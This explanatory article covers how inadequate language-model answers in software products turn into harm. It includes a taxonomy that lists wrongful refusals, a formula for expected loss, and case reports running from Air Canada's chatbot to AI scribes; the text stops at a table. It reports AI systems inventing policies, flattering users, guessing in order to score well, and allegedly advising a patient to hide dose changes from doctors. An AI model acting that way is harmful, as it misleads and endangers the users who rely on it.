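# Harms from inadequate language model responses in software products

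## How a bad answer inside a software product becomes a harm

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Many people use one through another product, such as a shop's support chat, a bank's help desk or a program that drafts notes for a doctor. The software passes a request to the model, then shows, stores or acts on whatever comes back. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* that more than 36,000 open-source projects of this kind were created on GitHub within six months.

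Even without an attacker, a language model may give a response that is false, omits something important, or suits most users but endangers one. The amount of damage depends partly on the model, and partly on what the surrounding software does with the response and who relies on it.

### One refund question, step by step

A customer of an imaginary online shop types, "My kettle stopped working after five weeks. Can I have my money back?" The shop lets customers return unwanted goods for 30 days and faulty goods for a year, so the right answer is yes.

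The customer is the end user, the person who interacts with the product. The shop is the deploying organisation, which puts the finished product to use. It probably bought the chat from an integrator, a company that builds a model into a product. The integrator pays the model developer, which trained the model, for access to it. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own chatbot.

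The chat program puts a system prompt in front of the customer's message. This prompt contains standing instructions that the customer usually never sees, such as to be polite, answer only from the shop's policies, and offer no credit above $20. The model has probably never encountered those policies, so the program has to look them up and add them to the request, a step known as retrieval. Shao and colleagues describe the usual method. Before launch, the software cuts the company's documents into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts that too and picks the passages with the closest vectors. Closeness is only a rough guide to relevance. ChatDocs, one of the applications in their study, returned cooking recipes in a search for documents on climate change because both mention temperature.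 For the kettle, the closest passage could easily be the 30-day rule on unwanted goods.

Many products also let the model call tools, which are small programs that read or change the company's data. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study built on real support conversations, describes an agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) with tools for reading customer records and searching shared documents. Another tool returns a ready-made reply that states the outcome and the deadlines, and the agent quotes this reply word for word. This makes the agent unlikely to misstate a deadline, though it could presumably still use the tool in the wrong case.

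The model receives all of this as one long text and produces a reply. A guardrail, which blocks, changes or redirects certain inputs or outputs, may then check the reply. The shop's guardrail might check for insults or for sums above the $20 limit. A polite, on-topic reply such as "Sorry, refunds close after 30 days" would pass even though it is wrong.

The harm depends largely on what the program does with the reply. If the program displays it, the customer can at least dispute it. If the program records it in the customer's file, staff may later read it as established fact. If the program sends an instruction straight to the payment system, money moves, or fails to move, without anyone checking. Such actions can also harm people outside the conversation. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents in companies, includes a support desk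 where two customer accounts look alike. An agent that picks the wrong account could change the order of an affected third party, someone who never opened the chat. Under Microsoft's *harms modeling* guidance, product teams list such people as "non-customer stakeholders" and consider how the technology could harm them.

### Kinds of inadequate response

Much of the public discussion is about hallucination, where a model presents a false statement as fact, but integrators have more than that to worry about. The examples below all involve the invented shop.

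| Kind of response | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | It contradicts the facts | "Refunds close after 30 days", for a faulty kettle |
| Incomplete | It omits something the user needs | It confirms the refund and omits the 14-day limit for posting the kettle back |
| Biased | It differs by group without good reason | It offers a credit to customers with English-sounding names and none to others with the same claim |
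| Unsafe for this user | It endangers this person, even if it suits others | It tells a customer who reported a burning smell to switch the kettle on again |
| Failing to escalate | It keeps a case that a qualified person should take over | It repeats the returns policy to a customer whose child the kettle scalded |
| Wrongly refusing | It withholds legitimate help | It declines to discuss the refund because the message contains the word "exploded" |
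| Unreadable to the next program | It breaks the format that other software expects | It writes "forty dollars" where the payment system needs 40.00 |

Omissions are easy to miss in testing. An agent can finish the customer's task without explaining the customer's rights, and a test that checks only the final database entry would count that as a success. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, therefore scores the steps an agent takes as well as the result.

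An operator's instructions can also cause a false reply. In one of the refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator forbids the agent to tell a customer that a refund was denied and instructs it to say that the request is with Finance. Nobody has sent the request to Finance, and the benchmark counts a reply that follows the instruction as wrong. A shop that found such an instruction behind false replies in its own chat would have to rewrite its system prompt, regardless of what it thought of the model.

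A response may have correct content but be in a form that the next program cannot read. The finance module of h2oGPT, a document-processing application that Shao and colleagues examined, needs its data in JSON, a strict text format. The model sometimes returned a different structure, which the software could not decode. At other times the software decoded the response, but the dollar sign was missing.

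### Why a fluent model can be wrong

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns that recur constantly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a model can still produce a plausible date when the training text mentions the real one only once or not at all. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) treats any model as an implicit classifier of statements as valid or invalid, and proves that its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when classifying. The paper also shows, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if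 the text contains no mistakes.

Later training reduces the errors, but the usual way of scoring models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues cite results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

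One proposal is to state the penalty for an error in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on the setting, since an invented meaning for an acronym does little damage, whereas a wrong capacity limit for a lift could do a lot. The integrator usually knows more about that setting than the model developer does.

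Recent models answer more factual questions correctly and guess less often. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly. Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model did not get right. A model with 60 correct answers out of 100 and a 4% rate would give one or two wrong answers and would abstain or answer in part on the other 38 or so.

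Training a model to be helpful can also make it sycophantic. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, warns of this tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. A researcher who wants criticism may get approval instead. In a support chat, the same tendency would favour a customer who writes that a colleague has already approved the refund.

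A shop cannot predict from general test scores how a model will handle its refunds. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the help desk of a simulated bank, which has 698 documents on products, rules and procedures. Its 97 tasks each need, on average, about 19 of those documents and nine or ten tool calls. A task counts as solved only if the bank's database ends in the correct state. The best combination of model and search method solved 25.5% of tasks, and no combination had more than a 13.4% chance of solving a task on all four of four attempts. Poor search explains only some of the failures, since the best model still solved only 39.7% of tasks when given exactly the right documents.

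Scores have roughly doubled since. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which comes from the same project, the highest listed result is 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max. The tasks are hard by design and the customers are simulated, so these figures don't measure how often real help desks fail. In one task, a customer wants both to dispute a payment and to raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, so the limit increase has to come first, but many agents followed the order in which the customer had asked. In another, the customer claims that the bank has approved a dispute that the system still shows as under review, and many agents credited the money without checking.

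*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts such failures by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the operation of the wider system. The kettle answer could come from any of these. The model might misread the right passage, retrieval might supply the wrong one, or a failed update might have left last year's policy in the database. The last two are integration defects, meaning faults in how the parts work together, and a builder can fix them without changing the model.

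### From error to harm

Harm is an outcome that damages a person or their interests, so it depends on what happens after the response. The customer with the broken kettle loses a little time if they ignore the wrong answer and phone the shop, but the same answer costs them the price of a new kettle if they believe it and buy one.

Published lists of harms often blur the distinction between a bad answer and the harm that results. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a page for product designers, includes "inaccurate" and "incomplete" output among its categories of harm. *List of Harms*, which adapts another Microsoft framework, calls "lacking accuracy" a hazard and "injury" the harm, as when a wrong diagnosis leads to unnecessary treatment. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) and *LAAF* (2026), a survey on accountability, use the word "harm" throughout but separate what a model puts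 out from what follows downstream. *LAAF* locates the downstream harms where model output replaces professional judgement in high-stakes work. The distinction matters in practice because model tests produce error rates without showing whether anyone was injured, and error rates can't be worked out from reports of injuries.

Financial harm, such as a lost refund, a fee or a bad purchase, is the easiest kind to recognise. Physical harm includes the burn from a kettle that the customer should not have switched on again, and psychological harm includes distress or a worsening of an existing illness. People can also lose an opportunity or a right, for instance when a wrong date makes them miss the deadline for a claim. These kinds overlap. Microsoft's *Types of harm* lists discrimination in lending under economic loss, but a refused loan is also a lost opportunity.

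The remaining two kinds concern groups. A demeaning portrayal, such as a text that presents people of one religion as criminals, can hurt readers even if they don't believe it. Worse service for some groups is harder to see because each reply may look acceptable on its own. According to Microsoft's page for designers, this bias may appear only in patterns across many users.

### A simple model of expected loss

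For harms that pass through somebody's reliance on a wrong answer, a short formula gives the expected total:

H = N × p × r × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of requests, and p is the share of responses that are wrong. Of the wrong responses, r is the share that somebody relies on. Of those, c is the share that somebody corrects in time, and L is the average loss from each one not corrected in time.

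Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's chat handles 100,000 requests and gets 2% of them wrong, or 2,000. Customers rely on half of those wrong responses, or 1,000, and staff correct 10% of these in time, which leaves 900. At $40 each, the expected loss is $36,000.

The loss depends heavily on the product and staff around the model. If the shop lets the software act on every response automatically, r rises to 1 and the loss doubles to $72,000, with the same model and error rate. If the shop keeps displaying the responses instead and staff catch half of the errors in time, the loss falls to $20,000. Customers who rely on a wrong answer are not necessarily careless. Over-reliance means acting on an output when a check would have exposed the error, and customers often have no way to check a shop's internal policy.

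The terms are hard to measure. The share r has to come from wrong responses only. A company that measures how often customers follow its chat in general may get r badly wrong, because people are less likely to follow an absurd error than a plausible one. Dollars are also a poor measure of some harms. For injuries, it makes more sense to stop multiplying before L and count cases by severity.

Even with correct inputs, H is an average, and very different situations can have the same average. The $36,000 could be 900 customers losing $40 each, or 899 losing $5 each and one losing $31,505. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they designed scores for agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their safety score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, much as the formula above multiplies frequency by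 loss. They leave that score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging would make an agent look fine if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1%. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

Averages also don't show who bears the loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the 100,000 requests come from customers who write in a second language. The chat gets 11.5% of their requests wrong and 1.5% of everyone else's. That makes 575 errors plus 1,425, or 2,000 in total, so the overall error rate is still 2%. If the other terms stay the same, the expected loss is $2.07 per request for the smaller group and $0.27 for the rest. The shop will see this difference only if it counts errors separately for each group, which requires some way to tell which group each request comes from.

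## Case reports: wrong or unsafe answers given directly to users

Each case report below describes one bad answer and what happened next. Some reports are based on a tribunal's findings or a company's admission, and others on tests by journalists or campaigners. The most serious come from lawsuits in which the plaintiffs have not yet proved their claims.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims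 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada's policy did not allow requests after the trip.

Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought a flight out for C$794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for C$845.38. On the day of the first purchase, Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late requests. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link in the chatbot's reply and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the two sides still could not agree.

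Moffatt went to the tribunal without a lawyer. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply conflicted with the airline's own policy page |
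| Air Canada gave the information negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its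 site against another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never submitted them. It also could not deduct a $200 coupon, because it had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it.

Rivers awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the same flights would have cost at the reduced fare. The decision's itemised prices give a difference of $670.88, so it seems to contain two $10 addition errors.

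The case does not establish that a language model made the mistake, though people often cite it as an example of that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. *A Word of Caution*, from the Canadian law firm McMillan, suggests that it may have been a rule-based program, which matches keywords in a question to prewritten replies. If so, the cause could have been an outdated script. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless presents the case under a heading about AI chatbot hallucinations. The decision does establish a failure by Air Canada, which published two versions of one rule and did not take reasonable care to keep the chatbot's version accurate.

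### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, logged some customers out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from an AI support bot, signed "Sam". eWeek quotes the bot's explanation that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but no such policy existed.

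The customer described the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News. Many programmers work on several computers, so a one-device rule would have made the product much less useful to them. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and that some complained the company had not told them they were writing to a machine. Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell then acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised.

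Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, attributes the logouts to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, the bug created unwanted sessions. Anysphere fixed it, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began to label AI replies in its support email.

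The user had asked the bot about a problem caused by a software fault. A human agent who did not know about the fault might have asked an engineer. The bot instead gave a plausible but false explanation, which Anysphere sent under a person's name. According to Truell, AI-assisted replies were the "first filter" for support email, so the company had already decided which messages a machine would answer first. It could have required the bot to quote the written policy whenever it cited one, or to pass fault reports it could not explain to staff.

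Goldman's article also includes a less dramatic complaint about the same support desk. Melanie Warrick, a co-founder of a healthcare start-up, reported a persistent error and got the same canned reply several times. Warrick thought the replies were probably AI-generated and stopped using the coding agent. The support desk lost this customer by failing to escalate the problem, without making a false statement.

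Most of the known loss in this case fell on Anysphere, though nobody has published the number of cancellations. Users who left because of the invented rule lost a product that would have let them work on several machines. The correction came quickly because Cursor's customers are programmers who discuss problems in public. A customer of an ordinary shop who receives a false explanation by email has no comparable way to find out that it is false.

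### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, running on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, reporters at two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions a small business owner might ask. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. City or state rules forbid the first two, and forbid the third except in rare circumstances.

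Quartz quotes the reply on housing: "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." This kind of discrimination has been illegal in the city since 2008, with some exceptions. In *Fight City Hall*, Wilkins describes the reply on tips as a wrong analysis of information the bot had just given, ending in the conclusion that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips". If Wilkins is right, better search would not have prevented this error, because the model drew the wrong conclusion from the material it had.

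The answers also varied. A tenants' lawyer asked the bot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and got a plain no. When reporters put the same question to it twice in the same words, both replies were very different from the lawyer's. The reporters thought the bot might be undergoing changes. Whatever the reason, an official who tried a few questions before launch could not have counted on users getting the same answers later.

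Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had acknowledged the risk at a panel in March 2024, when he alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." After the reporters published their findings, Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" (Fortune, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024), but he kept the bot online while staff worked on it. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" and was clearly labeled a pilot.

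The city's first visible change was to the warnings. The page already carried a note about incorrect content, but it now described the bot more prominently as a beta product and asked users to double-check its answers against the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The model had apparently not been instructed to say the same, because when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Asking users to double-check answers also defeats much of the purpose of a service meant to save business owners from searching through 2,000 pages.

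The bot stayed online for almost two more years. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city improved some of the bot's answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot, which cost around half a million dollars, "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. By February 4 the city had taken it down.

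The reporters documented the bot's answers, but their articles do not identify a business that acted on them. The only loss on record is the money spent. If an employer had followed the bot's answer about tips, the employer would have broken the law on the city's own advice. The workers, third parties who had never seen the chatbot, would have lost income and had little reason to suspect that software was involved.

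### Tessa and Kumma

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, gave advice that many adults could follow safely but that was dangerous for people with or at risk of these disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered Tessa on its website while it was closing its telephone helpline in 2023. Researchers had designed the bot to deliver a prevention programme through prewritten replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, tried it and published its recommendations, which included a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and regular weighing. Calorie counting and frequent weighing can be symptoms of an eating disorder. NEDA took the bot down within days.

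The prewritten replies had been a safeguard because clinicians could read them all in advance. Cass, the company that ran the bot for NEDA, had weakened that safeguard. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told the American broadcaster NPR that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract allowed for this. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it. By either account, the bot had changed since researchers tested it, and NEDA had not checked the new version before it reached users. Maxwell recognised the advice as harmful and did not follow it. It is not known how many people received similar advice and followed it.

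Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, answered children aloud using OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG reported that in its tests the bear explained where to find knives and how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in some detail. PIRG found that the toy's safeguards weakened as conversations went on, a problem that a short test before launch would probably miss. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its usage rules. FoloToy withdrew the bear and announced a safety review, then put the bear back on sale within weeks.

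PIRG's researchers held these conversations themselves, so the tests show what a child could have heard and do not record an injury. An explanation of how to light a match is harmless to most adults, and a model developer has little reason to block it for everyone, but FoloToy knew that small children would be listening. OpenAI could set rules for its customers and enforce them after a complaint, but FoloToy was responsible for adapting the model's behaviour to children and testing it in conversations as long as the ones children have with toys.

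### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

OpenAI is both the model developer and the integrator for ChatGPT. In 2026, several people sued the company over health advice ChatGPT gave. The accounts below are their allegations, and the news reports on these suits describe no court finding or settlement.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July (*ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, a Reuters report published by ARY News, 2026). Winters had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025 and consulted ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, which allegedly advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. When he later asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood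 clot. According to the complaint, his doctors thought that lack of movement had probably caused the embolism and that the tenderness had probably been a sign of clots.

The alleged error is therefore partly an omission. Rest is reasonable advice for many dizzy people, but someone with new symptoms after long inactivity needs a doctor to rule out a clot. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT had earlier advised him to consult a medical professional but later stopped doing so. He claims that it urged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended, even after his stay in hospital. He wants damages and a court order making ChatGPT end a conversation when a user needs immediate medical help. He has also asked the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health, which gives personalised advice based on users' medical records, until outside auditors have checked its safety.

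OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. Pusateri added that treating chatbots as the only cause of a medical outcome "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge" and could keep people from tools that help them. Winters, however, argued that the chatbot went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

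Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died of a seizure in February 2026 at the age of 31. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27. Their central allegation is that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also claim that it advised her to hide the changes from doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

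*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes the conversations, drawing on the complaint and on reporting by the New York Times. By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, in Chinese, and regarded it as a friend. In one exchange about an antidepressant, Wan asked whether the two of them could cut the pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and described this as a common method of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the newspaper that they had never heard of the term.

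If the quotations are accurate, the reply combined several faults that a product team would normally test for separately: it used an apparently invented medical term, supported a plan the user had already formed, and failed to send the user back to the doctor. It was also one message among thousands. A filter that examines each reply alone would have to detect the danger without information about the user's epilepsy, isolation and earlier requests for lower doses.

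Causation will be harder to prove than what the chatbot said. Wan's medication had become less effective around 2021, and she began having near-daily seizures well before the conversations at issue. Her parents must show that reducing the medication led to the fatal seizure and that she would not have reduced it without ChatGPT. Winters must similarly show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time. Stored conversations can help with part of this because they record what the user was planning before and after each reply. The tribunal in Moffatt could settle causation easily because the emails and refund application exactly matched the chatbot's instructions, and the loss was the difference between two prices.

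Two other suits concern drugs. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that he went to hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. In May 2026, the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose sued, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it keeps working to make ChatGPT safer.

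Several of the complaints against OpenAI focus on GPT-4o. According to ARY News, OpenAI found that an April 2025 update made the model overly agreeable and flattering, and rolled the update back. This supports the claim that GPT-4o could be sycophantic, but showing that the update affected a particular conversation would require checking the dates and messages. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, before Winters sued, so a court may rule on a model that the public can no longer use.

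### From single cases to frequency

A well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how it happened. Moffatt's case does this most completely, because a neutral decision-maker examined the answer, the reliance on it and the loss. In the Cursor case, the company admitted the answer and its source, but the evidence of loss is weaker. Testers recorded the answers from MyCity and Kumma, but nobody has documented a user who acted on them. The lawsuits allege by far the worst injuries, but their evidence is the least settled.

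Even a perfectly documented case does not show how common the harm is. ARY News cites a January 2026 OpenAI report that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If a bad answer seriously harmed one in a billion of these users on any given day, that would be about 15 people a year. At one in ten million, it would be about 1,460. A handful of lawsuits is compatible with either figure, because most people who come to harm never sue, and some who sue may be wrong about the cause. The lawsuits also leave out the people whom ChatGPT correctly sent to a doctor. Tests that put the same questions to a health product many times and count the errors are a better guide to how often it goes wrong.

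The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a few hundred dollars for over a year. Cursor's customers had a forum where they could reach other customers. The MyCity reporters chose questions on which a wrong answer would matter, so the share that the bot got wrong doesn't estimate its error rate for ordinary visitors. The city's "thousands" of accurate answers can't be used to estimate that rate either without a count of the inaccurate ones. Many wrong answers probably go unreported. A tenant who reads that a landlord may refuse a voucher, and so never applies for a flat, loses the chance to rent it but doesn't report the answer because they never learn it was false.

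## Case reports: errors that reached other people through records and automated actions

Most of the people at risk in the cases below never saw the model's output, unlike a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot. Someone else put the output into a record, or software acted on it directly.

### A football match that never took place

On November 6, 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam the year before.

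The decision drew heavy criticism, and the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing for another meeting on October 24. The police report stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, looked into the report for the home secretary. Cooke (2026) explains in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that there was no such match. One interviewee from the force said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

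The force's intelligence unit should have validated the report, but some of the material bypassed the unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the match took no part in preparing the report. Senior officers approved it anyway. The Home Affairs Committee, made up of MPs, questioned the force and reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot and that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, did not know about it at first. The officers who approved the report may therefore not have realised that they were reading AI output, though looking up the fixture would have revealed the mistake. The safety advisory group had the last chance to catch it, and the committee thought that the group did too little to challenge police evidence.

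The force was slow to find out what had happened, even when MPs asked. On December 1, Guildford told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping". On January 6, he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, but noted that others in the force knew about Copilot by his second appearance.

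Copilot's errors probably helped the police justify the ban, but there is no proof that the fans would have got tickets without them. The group decided on the ban on October 16, and the invented match appeared only in the report written for the meeting eight days later. Cooke reviewed a recording of the October 16 police briefing and found none of the report's inaccuracies in it. The committee, however, found that Copilot had also supplied some of the claims about Amsterdam, and that a letter the police sent to the group's chair on October 10, before the decision, contained material from an AI search. The later report also mattered, because the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on it, and the ban stayed in place.

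Some of the other errors in the report had nothing to do with AI. It claimed that 5,000 officers had policed the disorder in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a match in Paris. Guildford later described the 5,000 figure as a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police had disposed of the handwritten notes, so it is no longer possible to fully separate misunderstandings, exaggerations and AI output. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. A team is probably less likely to check a false search result that fits what it already believes.

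The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had made no findings as of its August 2026 update. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report, the inspectorate asks chief constables to put quality checks around intelligence that staff produce with AI, but it does not call for a ban.

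### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Hundreds of American police departments have bought software for the kind of work that West Midlands staff did without permission. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and writes a report, which the officer edits and approves. During a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers wrote as little as 10% of the text themselves (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports*).

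Fradella and White, who study criminal justice, describe an error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although the woman said in the body-camera footage that there were no threats. An officer noticed the contradiction while testing the tool on a past case, so the false allegation did no damage. In a live case, it could have influenced the charge. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so prosecutors and defence lawyers often settle a case with the police report as the main account of what happened.

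A stranger error attracted more attention. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports that a camera in Heber City, Utah, picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, and the drafting software wrote that the officer had become a frog. The anecdote's origin is uncertain. In a report in the AI Incident Database, an officer named Sever tells much the same story, but with *Harry Potter* on the television, and the report says only that Heber City was trying out similar software. An officer is likely to catch an error this obvious before signing the report, but could much more easily miss that a draft had dropped the word "no" from a witness's statement.

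The officer who reviews the draft was at the scene, an advantage the senior officers in Birmingham did not have. But the officer has to compare the draft with the recording, or at least with a fresh memory of the event, which takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save. Fradella and White cite a 2024 study of 85 officers and 755 reports, in which writing a report took nearly an hour. They conclude from the research so far that AI drafting does not make officers faster, and that errors can get through even when officers review the text. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month trial, and Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) says it had not saved them time.

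Other authorities have become cautious too. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that police in England and Wales paused the use of AI in court statements because of worries about accuracy. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged care (Jones, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, 2026). Officers also misremember and misquote people in reports they write unaided. To find out whether the software makes these errors more or less common, researchers would have to check both kinds of report against the same footage.

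### Notes from medical consultations

An AI scribe records and transcribes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then turns the transcript into a structured note. The doctor is supposed to read the note before it goes into the patient's file. Other doctors may later use the note to choose a treatment or renew a prescription.

Ontario's government approved 20 suppliers of such software for its health system. During selection, its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later reviewed the evaluators' comments and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved systems.

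| Error in the notes | Approved systems, out of 20 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 | A blood test that nobody had mentioned, or "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses |
| Wrong drug | 12 | A different medicine from the one the doctor prescribed |
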